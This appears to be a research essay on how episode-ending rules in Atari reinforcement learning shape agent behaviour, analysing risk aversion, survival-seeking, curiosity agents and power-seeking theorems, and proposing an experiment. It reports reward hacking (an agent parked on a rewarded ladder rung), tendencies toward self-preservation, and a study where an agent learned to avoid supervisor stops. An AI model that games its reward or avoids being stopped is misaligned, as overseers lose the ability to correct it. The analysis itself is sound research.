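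A paid sacrifice is a sharper test. Suppose the researcher changes the training game so that losing the first life at its start brings a bonus, and switches reward clipping off. Some training games would have to force the sacrifice, because an agent that never makes it can't learn what it is worth. (Q-learning can learn from actions that another program chose.)

| Test | Survival earns points | Terminal mark makes death costly | Habit |
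|---|---|---|---|
| Spare life instead of last life | Takes more risks | Equally careful | Equally careful |
| Bonus of 50r for the first life | Accepts | Refuses | Refuses |
| Bonus of 600r for the first life | Accepts | Accepts | Refuses |
| Further training without the mark | No change | Becomes less careful | Stays as careful |

Testing both bonuses distinguishes all three explanations. A bonus of 600r is worth more than the 500r that the life would have added to the final score, so refusing it is a mistake under either ending rule, with or without discounting. An agent that still refuses it after seeing the payoff many times is pursuing something other than its training objective.

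### The claim that agents become risk-averse

*Observe and Look Further* claims in one sentence that ending episodes when a life is lost makes agents risk-averse, because an action that ends the episode has a value of 0. The paper did not test this. Its own agents trained until game over or 50,000 steps, because the human player whose games they learned from had also played on after losing a life. Its closest comparison of behaviour is a plot of score against time for the best human and agent episodes in three games, which doesn't count deaths.

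The reason is also slightly wrong, since a fatal action still earns its own reward. More importantly, a risk-averse agent in the usual sense gives up some average return to make the outcome more certain, and life-loss termination doesn't train an agent to do that. An agent that expects 50 points from the rest of its life loses about 5 points on average by taking a 10% risk of death, and about 15 by taking a 30% risk. It should therefore take the 10% risk for 10 extra points, but not the 30% risk.

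A gamble that doesn't risk losing a life would help distinguish an agent trained with life-loss termination from a risk-averse one. Given a choice between a certain 10 points and a 50% chance of 22, the agent trained with life-loss termination should gamble, because the gamble is worth 11 points on average. A risk-averse agent may take the certain 10.

Oddly, *Observe and Look Further* contains a better candidate for true risk aversion. To keep learning stable without clipping rewards, it passes its value targets through the function

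$$h(z) = \operatorname{sign}(z)\big(\sqrt{|z|+1}-1\big) + 0.01\,z$$

which compresses large values much as a square root does. If nothing follows the gamble, the certain 10 points become 2.42, and the gamble averages only 2.01, so the agent takes the 10. The paper proves that the function leaves the best policy unchanged in a deterministic game. The effect may therefore have been small in its experiments, but sticky actions could bring it out.

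*A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* similarly says that life-loss termination helps agents value their lives more.

### Not dying instead of scoring

Neves, Batisteli and colleagues (2021) make a stronger claim in *Improving Experience Replay through Modeling of Similar Transitions' Sets*. They write that an agent whose episodes end at the first lost life may just learn not to die instead of accumulating rewards, and that this ending rule harms performance. They did not test this claim either. They compared a new way of storing experience with DQN on eight games, withholding the lives signal and ending every episode at game over. Each run lasted 100,000 frames, or less than half an hour of play, so the agents had little time to learn either habit.

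An agent's learned goal is hard to measure from its total score, which doesn't show whether the agent pursued small rewards or only learned to survive and picked up some points on the way.

The claim that life-loss termination rewards survival itself is wrong as a description of the training objective. Suppose an agent can either hide in a corner forever without scoring, or attack, earn 1 point per step for 20 steps and then die. With γ = 0.99 and life-loss termination, hiding is worth 0 and attacking is worth 18.2, because only points scored while alive count. If the designer also adds 1 point for every step survived, hiding is worth 100 and attacking is worth 36.4. The claim fits that survival bonus much better than it fits life-loss termination.

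It could still be true of the learned goal if agents learn to dodge early and are slow to learn anything else. That would be a training failure, and detecting it would require a test like the 600r bonus.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, explain why a survival bonus is so much more dangerous. They study reward functions that give credit for a step towards a goal as if the step were itself the goal. In their definition, a reward function $\hat r$ conflates the true reward r with the value V if, apart from a change of scale and a constant, it is a mixture of the two:

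$$\hat r = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta V, \qquad 0 < \beta \le 1$$

Their example has three states. An agent that tries to leave the waiting state has a small chance ε per step of reaching a stepping stone. The stepping stone gives −1 point per step, and from there the agent can go to a goal worth M points, which sends it back to the waiting state. With ε = 0.01 and M = 100, an agent that keeps going for the goal averages about 0.97 points per step. If the designer mistakenly rewards the stepping stone with 5 points, staying there earns 5 per step under the faulty reward, while going for the goal earns about 1.03. The agent therefore stays, and averages −1 per step under the true reward.

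Marklund and colleagues argue that such a failure is likely when the agent can't return often to the rewarding state but can easily stay in a valuable one that earns little. Survival in an Atari game can be such a state, and a bonus for each step would fit their example. Treating a lost life as terminal does not fit it, because this changes only the value of the fatal step, so the agent collects nothing from it by staying alive.

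Marklund and colleagues take their Atari cases from a 2018 study of agents that learned a reward function from human feedback. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent had to climb a ladder on the way to a key. It stopped at the top rung and stayed there because the learned function rewarded that position. Finishing the level ended the game, so the agent could collect the reward for finishing only once, but it could collect the reward for the rung at every step. The episode ending made the faulty reward worse but did not create it. Marklund and colleagues add that their formal definition is probably too strict for real learned rewards, and their theorem covers only the three-state example.

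### Curious agents that avoid dying

*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* trained agents on 48 Atari games without using the score. The agent's reward was a second network's error in predicting features of the next screen, so the agent received more reward for reaching situations that this network predicted badly. Because the reward did not include the score, the study could have isolated the effect of the end signal.

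Because the researchers had removed the end signal, the algorithm counted straight through a game over, as if the first screen of the new game were the next moment of the old one. In terms of the values V, the cost of dying was

$$\gamma\,\big[\,V(\text{playing on}) - V(\text{new game})\,\big]$$

The agents avoided dying anyway. The researchers explain that a game over returns the agent to the beginning, which it has seen many times and can predict well. In Breakout, the pattern of bricks becomes more complicated as the game goes on, and a new game brings back the familiar full wall. The agent seems to be protecting its life or its score, but its training used neither the score nor an end-of-episode signal.

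This is good evidence that things other than points and terminal marks can cause agents to avoid death. It is weaker evidence about the size of the effect, because the paper mentions the avoidance but gives no death counts. The explanation also applies only to the last life in Breakout, since losing a spare life doesn't reset the broken wall.

The study doesn't show what the end signal does alone, because the agents always trained without it. A second set of runs with the signal would have shown its effect. For example, if playing on is worth 40 and a new game 30, with γ = 0.99, dying lowers the agent's return by 9.9 without the signal and by 39.6 with it, because the algorithm no longer counts the new game. The curiosity reward is never negative, so the signal can only make a game over worse for the agent.

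The score was a poor guide to what these agents pursued. One version outscored random play in 75% of the games, and the researchers suggest this is because game designers tend to reward players for reaching new things. In a few games, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, a curious agent could score below random play. In two-player Pong, one network controlled both paddles, and its rallies grew longer until the emulator began cycling through background colours and stopped responding. A spectator might have thought the two players were cooperating to keep the ball in play.

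To test whether unpredictability could distract an agent, researchers put a television in a 3D maze with a reward at the far end. The agent could change the channel, and the new channel was random. The television slowed learning drastically, although some agents eventually reached the reward consistently. The maze could reveal distraction because watching random channels and reaching the reward required different actions. Atari experiments on death avoidance likewise need a situation in which avoiding death and pursuing another possible goal require different actions.

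### Most reward functions favour survival

Turner's *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a general reason why so many different goals lead to survival, with *Pac-Man* as one of its examples. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) reduces the game to three outcomes: a ghost kills Pac-Man now, he survives and eats a cherry, or he survives and eats an apple.

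If Pac-Man has three possible outcomes, death and two ways to survive, then three different rewards can be assigned to them in six ways. Death gets the highest reward in only two of these, so Pac-Man should avoid the ghost under the other four, even though survival has no reward of its own. With nine ways to survive, death is best in only a tenth of the assignments.

Turner's argument counts possible reward functions, but an Atari agent trains on only one, the score. If that score rewards dying, as it can in Road Runner or Q*bert, the count is irrelevant. Turner cites an agent that deliberately died before a harder level as an example of a badly specified reward.

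The argument also depends on death being final, so that it rules out every other outcome. Losing a spare life doesn't meet this condition under game-over termination, because Pac-Man returns and can still eat the apple. It does under life-loss termination, where the algorithm treats the loss as final.

Discounting weakens the argument further. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) proves that policies which maximise average reward over unlimited time, corresponding to γ = 1, tend to avoid a final state. It leaves the case of γ just below 1 to future work. With γ = 0.99, an outcome 30 seconds away has a weight of about 0.01, so keeping it available adds very little value.

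The *Pac-Man* example also shows that an agent can survive without having survival as a goal. One decision rule in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* ignores the rewards and picks each outcome with equal probability. With three outcomes, it avoids the ghost two times out of three without pursuing anything. According to a footnote in the same paper, treating a reward function as a description of a trained agent's goals is loose language.

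Turner's introduction describes agents whose learned objective puts staying alive first because staying alive improved their performance in training. This is a stronger version of the habit explanation. He presents it as an illustration of a possible future and calls it implausibly specific.

### The missing experiment

An experiment on learned goals would train agents under each convention and compare what they do in the same situations. For the ending rule, it could run as follows:

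1. Train several agents with life-loss termination and several with game-over termination, leaving every other setting alone.
2. Save copies during training, and compare copies with similar scores, so that a difference in skill doesn't pass for a difference in goals.
3. Let each copy play full games without further learning, and record deaths per hour and points per life.
4. Restore saved positions in which losing a life would raise the final score, and record how often each copy gives the life up.
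5. Resume training with the ending rules swapped, and see how quickly those choices change.

Changing the ending rule in step 3 would have no effect, because a trained network chooses its actions from the screens and the end signal affects it only during training. Sticky actions and frame skip affect play directly, so each copy should be tested under every combination of the two. A lower score in these tests may only mean that the agent's timing is off, so the choices in step 4 matter more.

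Deaths per hour and points per life are best read together. An agent that earns 300 points per life and dies 20 times an hour makes 6,000 points an hour, and so does one that earns 100 points per life and dies 60 times an hour. In a game with three lives, the first agent scores 900 and the second 300, so the full-game score doesn't show that they earn points equally fast.

The researcher would have to choose the positions in step 4 separately for each copy, because losing a life can raise a weak player's score but lower a strong player's, as the earlier two-level example showed. Each copy would play on many times from both branches, and the researcher would keep the positions where it scores higher on average after the death. If life-loss termination only speeds up learning, equally skilled copies should give up lives equally often in these positions. If it also changes what they pursue,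 the copies trained with it should refuse more often.

Clark and colleagues and Castro and colleagues took the first step by training agents under both rules, but they compared only the agents' scores. *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration* does the same.

Some recent work measures more than the score, but for other purposes. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026) counts lost lives separately and continues the episode after each one. *V-ICAL Bench* (2026) tests models that take video as input and distinguishes early successes, early deaths and episodes that reached the step limit. Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro each succeeded early in 25.7% of 342 episodes, but Flash died early in 40.6% and Pro in 34.5%. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) studies agents that must eat, drink, rest and avoid predators, and records their movements, reward components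 and network state at every step.

*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) comes closest to isolating the effect of the end signal, though not in Atari. An expert supervises an agent and can stop it, and further training is meant to make such stops rarer. In one test, the researchers set the reward for this training to zero but marked each stop as terminal. The agent still learned to avoid being stopped, and its success at the task collapsed, even though the method also pulls the agent towards its original behaviour. The researchers recommend treating a stop as a truncation instead, which puts γV(s′) back into the learning target. The ending rule changed what the agent avoided, and improvement at the task cannot explain the change.
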